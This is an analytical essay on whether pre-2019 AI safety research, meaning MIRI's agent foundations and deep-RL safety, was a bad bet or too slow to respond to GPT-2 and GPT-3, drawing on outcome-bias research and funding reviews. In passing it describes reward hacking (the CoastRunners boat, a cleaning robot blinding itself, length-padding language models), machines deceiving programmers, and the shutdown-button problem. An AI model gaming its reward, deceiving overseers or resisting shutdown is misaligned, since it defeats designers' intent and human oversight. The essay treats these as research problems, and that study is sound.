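# Judging pre-2019 AI safety research: was the original bet wrong, or the response to GPT-2 and GPT-3 too slow?

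## The two research programmes and the language models that unsettled them

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems, especially those that may one day match or exceed human abilities, from causing serious harm. Between 2012 and 2018, a small community did most of the technical work, mostly within two programmes. Agent foundations developed mathematical theory about ideal reasoners, while deep-RL safety dealt with neural networks that learn by trial and error. Neither concerned language models, the text-predicting networks behind ChatGPT that became the leading route to general-purpose AI after 2019. Critics have since argued that the researchers misdirected their effort.

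Both programmes addressed the alignment problem, which is how to build an AI system that does what people want. This is difficult because designers must specify what they want in a form that a machine can pursue, and a capable machine can satisfy the specification without doing what they intended.

### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is mathematical research on how an ideal reasoning agent should form beliefs, make decisions and reason about itself. From 2013 it was based mainly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out the agenda in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* and explained its purpose through an analogy with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the position on the board does not determine the next move. In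 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised solution that builds a tree of possible moves and backtracks through it. No computer can build the full tree for chess, but without the idea of the tree it is hard to justify confidence in a practical program's shortcuts. MIRI wanted a similar idealised solution for intelligence in general.

One problem on the agenda was how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. Mathematicians do this informally. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between prime numbers, it was tempting to become more confident in the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two), but ordinary probability theory gives no way to work out how much more. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) shows why with a digit of π. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit is a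 7, and suppose that φ is true. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, since any statement implies a true one. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). So a perfectly consistent reasoner must be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating any digits. The theory therefore can't represent the uncertainty of someone who knows how π is defined but hasn't done the calculation.

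This problem matters for safety because machines will constantly face it. As Soares and Fallenstein pointed out, an agent that predicts the consequences of a plan, or the effects of running a piece of software, may have all the rules and still lack the time to work out the result. The problem is severe for a system that designs a smarter successor, because if the system could compute the successor's every move in advance, the successor would not be smarter.

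MIRI's 2016 solution treats beliefs as prices in a market. Each sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, and the reasoner's probability for the sentence on a given day is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover adds to a list of established statements. A trader is a program that reads the prices and places orders. It exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings, given what the prover has established so far, rises without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit its prices, where "efficient" means roughly that the number of computing steps stays manageable as the days go by.

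The digits of π illustrate the criterion. Suppose the reasoner kept pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for ever larger n. About one digit in ten appears to be a 7, so a trader that sold one share in each claim would take in 30 cents and pay out 10 on average, and it could repeat the trade forever. To avoid exploitation, the price has to settle near 10 cents, even for digits that nobody has the resources to compute. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter version of the work, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) explained that the same argument covers any pattern an efficient program can detect. They listed twelve properties that a good reasoner about mathematics ought to have, designed for only two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that the other ten follow.

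They also proved that a computable algorithm meeting the criterion exists, though the 2016 paper called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses its resources inefficiently, and its guarantees hold only in the limit or after delays that the proofs bound poorly. Impracticality is a less serious flaw in a programme modelled on Shannon's tree, which is also impractical, but it meant that the result gave engineers nothing to run on a neural network.

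### Deep-RL safety

The second programme began with systems that engineers were already building. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train a network by gradient descent, a computer measures its error L on some examples, changes each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. Each step replaces the parameters θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L(θ) is the direction in which the error rises fastest and η sets the size of the step. In deep reinforcement learning, the network controls an agent that acts in an environment, such as a video game, and receives a numerical reward. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely.

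Deep-RL safety is research on how training with deep reinforcement learning goes wrong and how to prevent it. From about 2015, its main centres were OpenAI (a San Francisco laboratory founded in December 2015), DeepMind (Google's laboratory in London) and several university groups.

The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

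Six months earlier, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had called this kind of failure reward hacking, in which an easy solution maximises the formal objective but perverts the designer's intent. In its running example, an office-cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its own vision. The same robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker than going round it, try a wet mop on an electrical outlet, or carry habits from the office into a factory, where they are dangerous. It would also need to tell a stray candy wrapper from a stray phone without asking the staff every time.

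These problems appealed to researchers because experiments on them could begin immediately. After the boat race, OpenAI proposed letting agents imitate human players, having people judge the agents' behaviour, and inferring a common-sense reward from many similar games. The second idea grew into preference learning, which trains a system on people's comparisons of its outputs. Preference learning, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), later became a standard way to make language models follow instructions.

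### Language models

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. During training, the network reads a passage and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. The error is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually comes next. If p is 0.2, the error is about 1.61; if p is 0.8, it is about 0.22. Gradient descent adjusts the network's parameters to reduce this error across a large part of the text on the web. To produce text, a program picks a word according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats the process.

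Such a system fits neither of the older pictures well. The ideal agent of MIRI's theory has beliefs, preferences and a procedure for choosing the best action, each of which a mathematician can study separately. A freshly trained language model has no such separate parts to inspect. Nobody writes a goal into it, and whatever it has learned about the world is spread across the same parameters that produce the next word. It also differs from the deep-RL agent, whose actions affect what it encounters next, because a language model in training predicts a fixed text that its guesses do not change.

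Safety researchers had largely set language systems aside. The DeepMind paper *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) observed that most earlier writing on alignment assumed a "delegate agent", which acts in the world on a person's behalf, often physically. It suggested that language systems had received less attention because people thought them unable to do serious harm. It cited *Concrete Problems* (Amodei and colleagues), which had described systems that only make recommendations to people, such as speech systems, as typically having "relatively limited potential to cause harm".

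"No goal and no environment" describes only the raw model. Preference learning reintroduces a reward, and with it reward hacking. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a language model that learns to write long explanations because the reward treats length as quality. By 2021 OpenAI was training a model, WebGPT, to browse the internet, which is an environment. The absence of a goal is also disputed. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Dario Amodei, the first author of *Concrete Problems* and now head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that models inherit humanlike motivations from their training text. Language models at first broke with the deep-RL picture and later moved partly back towards it, so some of the older work may have kept its value.

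### The groups and their turns, 2012 to 2024

- 2012: MIRI, still called the Singularity Institute, was coming to the end of a period devoted mainly to building communities concerned with existential risk.
- 2013: MIRI made agent foundations its main work.
- 2015: OpenAI opened and took up deep reinforcement learning.
- 2016: researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley gave deep-RL safety its problem list in *Concrete Problems*.
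- 2017: MIRI moved its main effort to a new and largely unpublished programme that sought an alternative to gradient descent, while OpenAI and DeepMind researchers together trained agents on human comparisons.
- 2018: researchers at both laboratories proposed ways to help people judge work too hard for them to judge unaided.
- 2019: OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, and its safety researchers began to apply preference learning to such models.
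- 2020: OpenAI released GPT-3, which could take on new tasks from a few examples, and MIRI announced that its 2017 programme had largely failed.
- 2021: DeepMind researchers turned to the alignment of language systems in the paper by Kenton and colleagues.
- 2022: OpenAI released InstructGPT and then ChatGPT, both products of preference learning.
- 2023: MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research.
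- 2024: MIRI explained that change of priorities in a public strategy update.

MIRI's 2020 announcement concerned its 2017 programme, which is distinct from agent foundations. But a commenter on the essay *The Field of AI Alignment* recalls that many people took MIRI's defeat as a sign that any approach similar to agent foundations was doomed.

Some of OpenAI's safety researchers also built language models. *What just happened?*, a critical history by a researcher who joined the company in 2021, recounts that Amodei pushed for GPT-2 and GPT-3 partly on the ground that safety research needed a model able to discuss human values. The author thinks this work mostly sped up AI. The account rests partly on memory and second-hand reports, but it suggests that OpenAI's safety staff contributed to the development of language models.

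### Two complaints

Critics of the earlier research often make two complaints together. The first is that the researchers chose the wrong thing. Judging this depends on what people could have known when the choice was made, in 2013 for MIRI and about 2015 for deep-RL safety. The second is that they kept at it too long. Judging this requires the date of the evidence that should have changed a group's mind and the date the group changed it. For example, in April 2020, fourteen months after GPT-2, DeepMind (2020) was still using the CoastRunners boat to explain badly designed rewards. That example is relevant only to the second complaint, and it is weak evidence of what the laboratory's staff were working on because it is just an illustration in an article.

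The original bet could have been wrong without the response being too slow, and vice versa. A researcher who took up deep reinforcement learning for good reasons in 2016, but was still studying toy games out of habit in 2022, made a sound bet and updated too slowly. One who picked a hopeless theory in 2013, but dropped it at the first contrary result, made a bad bet and updated quickly.

What funders should do today depends on which mistake was made. If the original bet was wrong, they should improve how they choose projects. They should ask which kind of AI system each proposal depends on, and spread their money across several possibilities. Researchers should favour problems that would still matter if the technology changed. If the response was too slow, funders can keep choosing projects as they do now but should change how they manage grants. They should agree beforehand what evidence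 would end or redirect a programme, review it on fixed dates, and pay for people to retrain so that they can change subject without losing their careers. A wrong diagnosis does harm in either case. Funders who punish a reasonable bet because it lost will drive researchers towards whatever technology is currently ahead, and funders who respond to poor selection with more frequent reviews will keep choosing poorly, although they will notice sooner.

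An argument in the comments on *What just happened?* about whether Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, should have given MIRI more money in 2016 shows how much the judgement depends on the date. Wei Dai, whose ideas on decision theory appear in MIRI's agenda, objected that the money would have paid for a small team's plan to build a self-improving AI. The history's author asked for evidence that MIRI still held that plan in 2016. Dai could offer only the lack of a clear retraction and what a former MIRI researcher had later told him. The author also replied that this kind of plan fails gracefully, since it starts with theory rather than with training large systems that nobody understands. Because GPT-2 did not yet exist, the dispute is entirely about the quality of the bet. Funders can apply the author's point by asking applicants what will be left if their project fails.

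Some researchers would reverse the second complaint. John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024) compares the field to a drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see. If Wentworth is right, too many people left the hard theoretical problems for problems that are easy to study with current models, and funders should pay some of them to go back.

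## How to separate a bad bet from a slow update

Anyone judging the choices of 2013 or 2015 today already knows how they turned out. A fair assessment has to judge the original bet only on what researchers could have known at the time, then judge their response by adding later evidence in the order it arrived.

### Four steps

The first step is to date the choice, which is complicated because staff and funders renew a research programme every year. A workable rule is to count the decision to start a programme as the bet and every renewal as part of the response. A new programme is a new bet with its own date, so MIRI's 2017 programme is a separate bet from agent foundations.

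The next step is to list what was knowable on that date: papers, experimental results, forecasts and arguments, including any that the group missed but could have found with reasonable effort. The list may differ between groups, since a laboratory's staff see its results before outsiders do. Later writing can sometimes help to fill in the list. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* reviews the forecasting record of MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and argues that in the early or mid-2000s it was unreasonable to be very confident of a fast take-off, a rapid jump from roughly human ability to far beyond it, because the arguments had significant gaps. Part of its evidence is that other people later published counterarguments that changed some minds. This use of later work is fair if the counterarguments required only thought, but not if they rested on experiments that nobody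 had run at the time.

Then the judge compares MIRI's choice with the alternatives open at the time. GPT-2 didn't exist in 2013, so MIRI can't have been wrong not to study it then. MIRI could have kept building communities, studied the machine-learning systems of the day, or saved its money.

The judge should assess the response to GPT-2 and GPT-3 only after assessing the original bet. It helps to write down the verdict on the bet before opening any later documents. Some delay in the response is reasonable, because researchers who change subject give up skills and unfinished work.

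### Four verdicts, and execution as a separate cause

| | Prompt update | Slow update |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound bet** | The group made neither mistake. If the programme produced little, it may simply have been unlucky. | The group chose reasonably but kept going after the evidence had turned. |
| **Unsound bet** | The group chose badly but limited the damage. | Both complaints are correct. |

A bet can be unsound because the group's view of the future was unreasonable, or because the project didn't follow from a reasonable view. The same test applies to bets that turned out well. Staking everything on language models in 2013 because of a hunch would have been unsound, even though it would look brilliant today.

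A programme can also fail through poor execution, for example because it hired the wrong people or had nobody in charge. In the comments on MIRI's 2025 fundraising appeal, an employee giving a personal view wrote that projects had a chance only when someone with a clear and ambitious vision owned them, and that small, clear projects worked out more often than large or vague ones. These lessons are about how to run research and don't settle which research to choose. A funder who concludes that a subject was hopeless because a badly managed project failed may abandon a good subject.

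One way to detect poor execution is to check whether the group achieved what it set out to do. By that test, MIRI's theorists executed their work on logical induction well. Critics can still say the result was of little use for safety, but that is an objection to the choice of problem.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and serve only to show how a good choice can lose. Let q be the probability, judged on the date of the choice, that general AI will come from large trained networks. Suppose that a year of theory work is worth 1 unit if it does and 10 units if general AI comes by some other route. A year of work on current systems is worth 6 units if general AI comes from large trained networks and 2 units otherwise. The expected values are:

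- Theory: 1 × q + 10 × (1 − q) = 10 − 9q
- Current systems: 6 × q + 2 × (1 − q) = 2 + 4q

Theory and current systems are worth the same when 13q = 8, or q ≈ 0.615. Below that, theory is the better choice. At q = 0.3, theory is worth 7.3 units and current systems are worth 3.2.

A group that reasonably put q at 0.3 made a sound bet by choosing theory, because theory's expected output was 7.3 units and the alternative's was 3.2. Even if the group's estimate is right, there is a 30 percent chance that it will end up with 1 unit when the alternative would have produced 6. Critics will then compare 1 with 6, but the bet should be judged by the expected outputs.

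The same figures can describe the response to new evidence. If the evidence raises q to 0.8, a year of theory is worth 2.8 units and a year of work on current systems is worth 5.2. The group therefore loses 2.4 units for each further year it spends on theory, and has to weigh that against what it would lose by switching. A result should raise q more the more surprising it would be if general AI were coming by another route.

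When q is close to the threshold, the verdict on the bet means little. At q = 0.6, theory leads by only 4.6 to 4.4, so a group that picked the other option would have made at most a small mistake.

The threshold also depends heavily on the payoffs. Mathematical results about ideal agents might apply to any sufficiently capable system, which would make theory worth 4 units instead of 1 if general AI came from trained networks. The value of theory would then be 10 − 6q, and the threshold would rise to 0.8. If theory were still worth 1 unit in that case, but 6 units instead of 10 if general AI came by another route, its value would be 6 − 5q and the threshold would fall to about 0.44. Two people with the same estimate of q can therefore reach different conclusions about what MIRI should have done.

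In MIRI's defence, the same employee said that the choice between deep learning and symbolic AI (systems built from explicit symbols and rules) had never been crucial to MIRI's case, since any sufficiently powerful system would be very hard to make safe. That may be right about the danger, but a verdict on the bet depends on the value of the research, and a particular kind of research could be much more useful for one approach than for another even if both were equally dangerous.

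The example leaves out several things, most importantly the value of variety across the field. Suppose a second group doing the same kind of work adds only half as much as the first. At q = 0.5, a group working alone would add 5.5 by choosing theory and 4 by choosing current systems. Once one group has taken up theory, a second theory group would add only 2.75, while a group working on current systems would still add 4. The threshold for the second group drops from 0.615 to about 0.35. A judge therefore needs to know what everyone else was doing at the time. Agent foundations looks like a better bet if hardly anyone else was attempting it. The field as a whole could also have been badly balanced even if each group's choice made sense on its own.

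A single probability doesn't settle the case of deep-RL safety either. The agents it studied were trained networks, and researchers who took it up in 2015 were right to bet on those. If they made a mistake, it was in judging how likely the networks leading to general AI were to learn mainly by trial and error rather than by predicting text.

The example also treats all researchers as interchangeable. A mathematician may do excellent theory and mediocre experiments, so their payoffs will differ from an engineer's. A theory that needs twenty years to mature is also worth less if general AI arrives in ten.

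### Outcome bias

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, ran five experiments with students to test whether people can judge a decision separately from its result. In each, they gave the students all the relevant information the decision-maker had, plus the outcome. A fair judge would have ignored the outcome, because the decision-maker couldn't have known it.

In the first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. The decision's average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, the average difference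 was 0.70. The researchers asked the last eight subjects whether outcomes ought to count, and seven said no. Those seven still showed the bias, as did all four subjects who said they had not taken the outcome into account.

The third experiment is closer to the dispute about AI safety, because subjects also learned the outcome of the option that the decision-maker turned down. Forty subjects rated choices between gambles on a scale from −30 to 30. In one, a man took a certain $200 over an 80 percent chance of $300. Subjects' average rating of his decision was 15.1 when they learned that the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 when they learned that it would have paid $300, although he received $200 in both versions. Critics of the theorists of 2013 are in a similar position, because they have since seen a neglected option pay off.

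Outcomes can also distort judgements of how well someone updated. In the fifth experiment, 111 students imagined that a classmate was drawing cards for them both, and that each of them would win $20 for every red card. One deck was half red, and the other was a "mystery deck" of unknown composition. In one version, the classmate drew first from the mystery deck and then from the half-red one. After two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose again and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. Yet the losing classmate had responded better to the evidence, since a black card from the mystery deck suggests that it has few reds and is a reason to switch, while a red card is a reason to stay.

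The fourth experiment should particularly concern funders, who make the same kind of prediction when deciding whether to support a group again. Baron and Hershey asked 29 subjects to predict physicians' future competence on a scale where 100 meant the most competent in the United States. They excluded predictions from anyone who thought the outcome should count or was unsure whether it should. The remaining subjects still rated physicians slightly lower after a bad outcome, by 3.41 points on average.

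These experiments used small samples of students judging simplified stories, and many students gave the same rating whatever the outcome. But *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the first experiment in a much larger, preregistered study of 692 people online and again found that outcomes affected the ratings.

It is less certain why people do this. One possibility is that a death on the operating table draws attention to the arguments against operating. Baron and Hershey tested this in their second experiment by asking 41 subjects how important each argument was. Knowing the outcome changed the answers for operations a physician had chosen, but not for operations the patient had chosen or for decisions about diagnostic tests, so the explanation is at best partial.

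Outcome bias differs from hindsight bias, in which people who know what happened overestimate how likely it seemed beforehand. In the example above, hindsight bias would make a critic think a reasonable q in 2013 was 0.7 when it was 0.3. Outcome bias would make the critic judge the decision more harshly even while accepting 0.3. A critic may have both biases.

Baron and Hershey gave two situations in which outcomes are fair evidence about the quality of a decision. If the decision-maker knew things that the judge doesn't, a bad result is some reason to suspect bad reasoning. Failure is therefore more informative about MIRI's largely unpublished 2017 programme than about agent foundations, whose reasons anyone can read. People can also learn about the odds from outcomes in a series of similar decisions. A funder with a hundred grants for speculative theory can learn a good deal from how many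 succeed, but one programme's failure is little evidence about the odds it faced.

### Rules of evidence

Baron and Hershey advised analysing a decision that turned out badly again, from the decision-maker's point of view at the time. They also warned that understanding the bias is not enough to remove it, so even a judge who means to be fair needs records written before anyone knew the result.

The main rule is that dated documents outrank memory. In the comments on MIRI's 2025 fundraising appeal, a critic wrote that Yudkowsky had said in a Facebook group, around 2015 or 2016, that deep learning was not the "royal road" to general AI and that symbolic AI was more likely to get there. Elsewhere, the same critic dated the exchange to about 2017. The recollection seemed to show what MIRI's best-known researcher thought of trained networks while agent foundations was MIRI's main work, and the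 critic used it to argue that Yudkowsky had later changed his mind without explaining why. Another commenter called the claim made up, and a third asked for the original post, saying that it would count against Yudkowsky's record if it existed. On 18 January 2026, after finding the old comments, the critic added a correction saying that they had misremembered important details of exchanges from around 2016 to 2018 and that readers should treat the recollection as unreliable.

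The critic deserves credit for checking, and for leaving the original claim visible beside the correction. But until then, people were arguing about an organisation's judgement on the basis of a ten-year-old memory that was later withdrawn. The withdrawal removes that memory from the evidence, but it doesn't show that Yudkowsky expected deep learning to succeed.

A document is good evidence only for its own date and subject. The commenter who disputed the recollection quoted a 2008 essay in which Yudkowsky said traditional symbolic AI would not produce general intelligence on a computer of any size. That makes the critic's version less likely, but Yudkowsky could have changed his mind in eight years. He was dismissive of neural networks in the same essay, so quoting only one of these views would mislead.

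Judges should be careful with what people say about their own past bets. The MIRI employee called agent foundations a "slam dunk at the time" and described a research push of 2020 and 2021 as the right bet, although the push had produced essentially nothing. Both judgements could be correct, since a sound bet can fail. The employee added that MIRI's staff seem well calibrated about their projects' chances of success, meaning that about 30 percent of the projects they rate at 30 percent work out. This is only an insider's impression without a list of dated forecasts that outsiders could check.

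The missing retraction that Wei Dai pointed to is also weak evidence about MIRI's plans in 2016, because organisations often drop plans without announcing it.

An admission of failure carries more weight because a group has reason to avoid making one, but it is mainly evidence about the result. MIRI's 2020 announcement gave outsiders good reason to believe that its 2017 programme hadn't worked. To judge whether the programme had been worth trying, they would still need to know what MIRI knew in 2017.

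## Was agent foundations a reasonable choice between 2012 and 2016?

MIRI made this bet in 2013, when it dropped the name Singularity Institute and turned to full-time technical research. Its fullest statement of reasons, the agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, came out a year later. The delay makes the agenda slightly weaker evidence, since people tend to find good reasons for choices they have already made. But it predates logical induction, MIRI's best-known result, so that success could not have influenced its reasoning. The stakes were modest, since MIRI's whole budget was about $950,000 in 2014 and $1.65 million in 2015.

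### Four tests for choosing a problem

Soares and Fallenstein wanted problems that were concrete enough for immediate progress, uncrowded, about making AI safe rather than more capable, and too risky to leave for AI systems to solve later. They admitted that without a working design, researchers could not begin most of the work on aligning a real system. So they looked for problems facing "almost any sufficiently advanced AI system", whether it arrived in ten years or a hundred.

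One such problem comes from decision theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $3 and the other player gets nothing. A program playing against an exact copy of itself should cooperate, because the copy will make the same choice and the program will get either $2 or $1. Under standard causal reasoning, it should defect, because the copy's move is treated as fixed and defecting earns $1 more against either move. Nobody had a satisfactory theory of what would follow if the program chose differently, especially if its opponent ran the same algorithm in another programming language or matched its choice only 98 percent of the time.

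The puzzle is the same whether the program is a neural network or a set of hand-written rules, and people could start working on it immediately. By 2014 a group that included Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano had designed programs that read each other's source code and decide what to do based on what they can prove about their opponent. Some of these programs cooperate reliably and still can't be exploited. So at the time of the bet, MIRI had good reason to call at least part of its agenda tractable.

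The agenda was also uncrowded. Soares and Fallenstein thought program verification, which checks mathematically that code meets its specification, was crucial, but they left it out because a large community already worked on it. Hardly anyone in 2013 was looking for ways to align smarter-than-human machines, so the lack of other researchers is only weak evidence that people had looked at MIRI's problems and found nothing worth doing.

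It was harder to show that the research was focused on safety. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that decision theory and logical uncertainty sounded to some people like general AI theory, and that progress on them might help anyone build intelligent systems. They replied that the rest of the field might never develop the theory, because flawed methods could be good enough to make a machine powerful but not safe. A machine that defects against its own copy could still be very capable. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, trace the worry about speeding up AI to posts by Wei Dai from 2011 onwards. Dai gave it as a reason for stopping his work on decision theory. MIRI could therefore have considered this objection before it made its choice.

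The delegation argument assumes that AI systems will eventually do much of the research themselves. A capable automated engineer could improve computer vision even if its own sight were poor, and would have reason to. But if a machine has an incentive to deceive its programmers, they can't safely ask it to design the safeguards against deception. This argument is convincing for what MIRI called error tolerance, the design of systems that let people correct them. A typical problem there is to find preferences that make a machine shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it any reason to press the button itself or to stop others from pressing it. The argument is weaker for logical uncertainty, where Soares and Fallenstein said only that people need to understand what good reasoning is before they can ask a machine to approximate it.

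So the tests favoured different topics. Error tolerance was clearly about safety and clearly unsafe to delegate, but work on it had produced only toy problems, such as the shutdown button, and partial solutions to them. Soares and Fallenstein found the largest number of tractable questions in the design of reliable reasoners, which includes logical uncertainty and which an engineer would be less likely to recognise as a safety problem.

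### What MIRI expected and what it got

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, predicted how much progress the organisation would make in each area and later scored how much it had made. In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), a score of 1 means limited progress, 3 means modest and 5 means sizable.

| Area | 2015 predicted | 2015 achieved | 2016 predicted | 2016 achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
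| Logical uncertainty and naturalised induction | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Error tolerance | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Value specification | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Naturalised induction is the problem of how a reasoner can learn about a world it is part of. Vingean reflection means reasoning about an agent smarter than oneself, and value specification means getting a machine to learn what people want.

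Soares graded his own organisation's work on a scale with unequal steps, and he scored each area by its largest result, so ten modest results would still earn a 3. But his predictions added up to 13 for 2015 and 15 for 2016, and his scores had the same totals. He seems to have judged the overall pace well but misjudged where progress would come. The theory of reasoning did better than he expected, and the two areas closest to safety in practice did worse. For error tolerance, he predicted a 3 in both 2015 and 2016 and scored it a 1 each time, then predicted a 1 for 2017.

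Nobody had these figures in 2013, so they can't count against the original choice, but they are relevant to the decisions to renew it. After 2015, MIRI had some evidence that its methods suited the problems whose solutions were furthest from producing a safe machine. That would matter less if progress on reasoning eventually made the other problems easier, which was the promised benefit of the agenda, but the scores showed no sign of this by the end of 2016.

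### What the theory was supposed to do

Even sympathetic readers found it hard to say how a theory of ideal reasoning would make an actual AI system safer. Jessica Taylor, then a MIRI researcher, tried to explain the motivation for this work around the start of 2017, and MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) pointed readers to her account. She distinguished reasoning that a system's designers understand from the reasoning it produces inside the system, which they don't understand by default. The designers of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, understood its search through possible moves and its training method, but they didn't understand in the same way how the trained network judged a position.

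MIRI wanted the important reasoning to happen at the level that designers understand, because a search for good predictions or good plans might otherwise produce an internal process with aims of its own. By 2017 Taylor and two colleagues were studying how even an idealised method of prediction could give rise to misaligned subagents. MIRI's theorists assumed that people could find a tidier way to build general AI, or at least learn something useful by trying. It is unfair to say they simply assumed that general AI would be tidy and logical, since their concern about subagents applies to trained networks too.

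Rice and Manheim distinguished four arguments for agent foundations research, which its supporters had often conflated. The weakest, incidental utility, is that the research will be of some use, for example by revealing how a flawed decision procedure could go wrong. This argument is easy to accept, but it doesn't show that any organisation should make the research its main activity.

A stronger argument for agent foundations is that people are too confused about concepts such as agency to align an advanced system, and that trying to do so now is like trying to reach the Moon without calculus. On this view, the research is meant to reduce that confusion, which is called deconfusion, and needn't produce an exact theory. Critics reply that machine learning research also reduces confusion. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, has added that an inexact theory can't support the many steps between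 it and a working system.

The remaining two cases, precise specification and prediction, do require an exact theory. Precise specification aims to use the theory to build at least one advanced AI system whose actions people can understand and predict to a satisfactory standard. Prediction aims to let people understand and predict every AI system's actions to that standard, including those of trained networks whose workings nobody can follow. One objection to both is that good reasoning may be too messy for any exact theory. Taylor attributed a view of this kind to Christiano.

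These cases differ in how much theory is worth if general AI comes from large trained networks. A theory that allows people to build one understandable system is worth little if every laboratory builds another kind, while a theory that predicts how any system behaves would keep its value but is far harder to find. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had argued for prediction, although some critics seemed to think it was MIRI's goal. MIRI's staff mostly argued for deconfusion, which falls in between. The earlier worked example valued theory at either 1 unit or 4 in that case, and much of the disagreement about MIRI is over which figure is closer to the truth.

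Deconfusion also has a practical disadvantage. Failure is harder to see than it would be for a group that promises an exact theory, because a group that promises to become less confused can nearly always report some progress. Funders in 2014 would have found it difficult to agree with MIRI on what result should end the programme.

### What critics said at the time

The earliest detailed criticism came before the bet, in May 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute. One of his objections was that the institute neglected the difference between an agent, which acts to achieve goals, and a tool such as Google Maps, which works out an answer and leaves the person to act on it. Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, replied within a few months (MIRI 2016). Karnofsky's distinction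 required no experiment, so MIRI could take it into account in 2013. It counts most against work on how agents should make decisions, and less against work on logical uncertainty, because a tool that forecasts the effects of a plan also has to reason about calculations it hasn't finished.

The most thorough criticism came in 2016, when Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's research before deciding on a grant. MIRI submitted five pieces of work from the previous 18 months, four on logical uncertainty and one on machines that reason about their own computations. Four of the five were papers, and two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) read each one. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also wrote reviews. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth piece, logical induction, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey,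 Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk, assessed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. Staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress and that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might fund. It called the second judgement especially tentative, but its advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Reviewers found most of the papers "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with one notable exception. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years.

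The review has weaknesses as a measure of MIRI. All four advisers had just helped write *Concrete Problems*, which set out a competing list of research topics. Open Philanthropy had also asked for work by newer staff, to see what an additional employee might contribute. It chose not to review a paper MIRI had written for an academic audience. But some reviewers were less hostile than others. Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest and had worked with MIRI before, was the most optimistic of the advisers.

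Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to pay for four to six more researchers, but it had doubts about the research and gave $500,000 for one year instead. It recognised that its judgement might be wrong, since few people were qualified to assess the work, and that MIRI was bringing new people and unusual ideas into a neglected field. It also credited MIRI with explaining the alignment problem early, and added some money for the time that senior staff had spent on the review. This is roughly how a funder should treat a programme that it expects to fail but thinks might succeed.

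MIRI accepted many of the criticisms as reasonable. Soares had expected the outside reviewers to be unimpressed, and had given one paper an 8 percent chance and another a 20 percent chance of being judged good on its own. But he pointed out that both papers had led directly to logical induction, so the reviewers had judged early work without seeing its result. He also admitted to explaining the agenda badly. Dewey had asked which specific failure an AI system would show if its programmers didn't understand logical uncertainty, and Soares had tried to answer when he should have said that MIRI mostly didn't choose problems that way. As a result, Dewey had spent 100 hours on the subject but had been evaluating a different case for the work from the one MIRI believed in.

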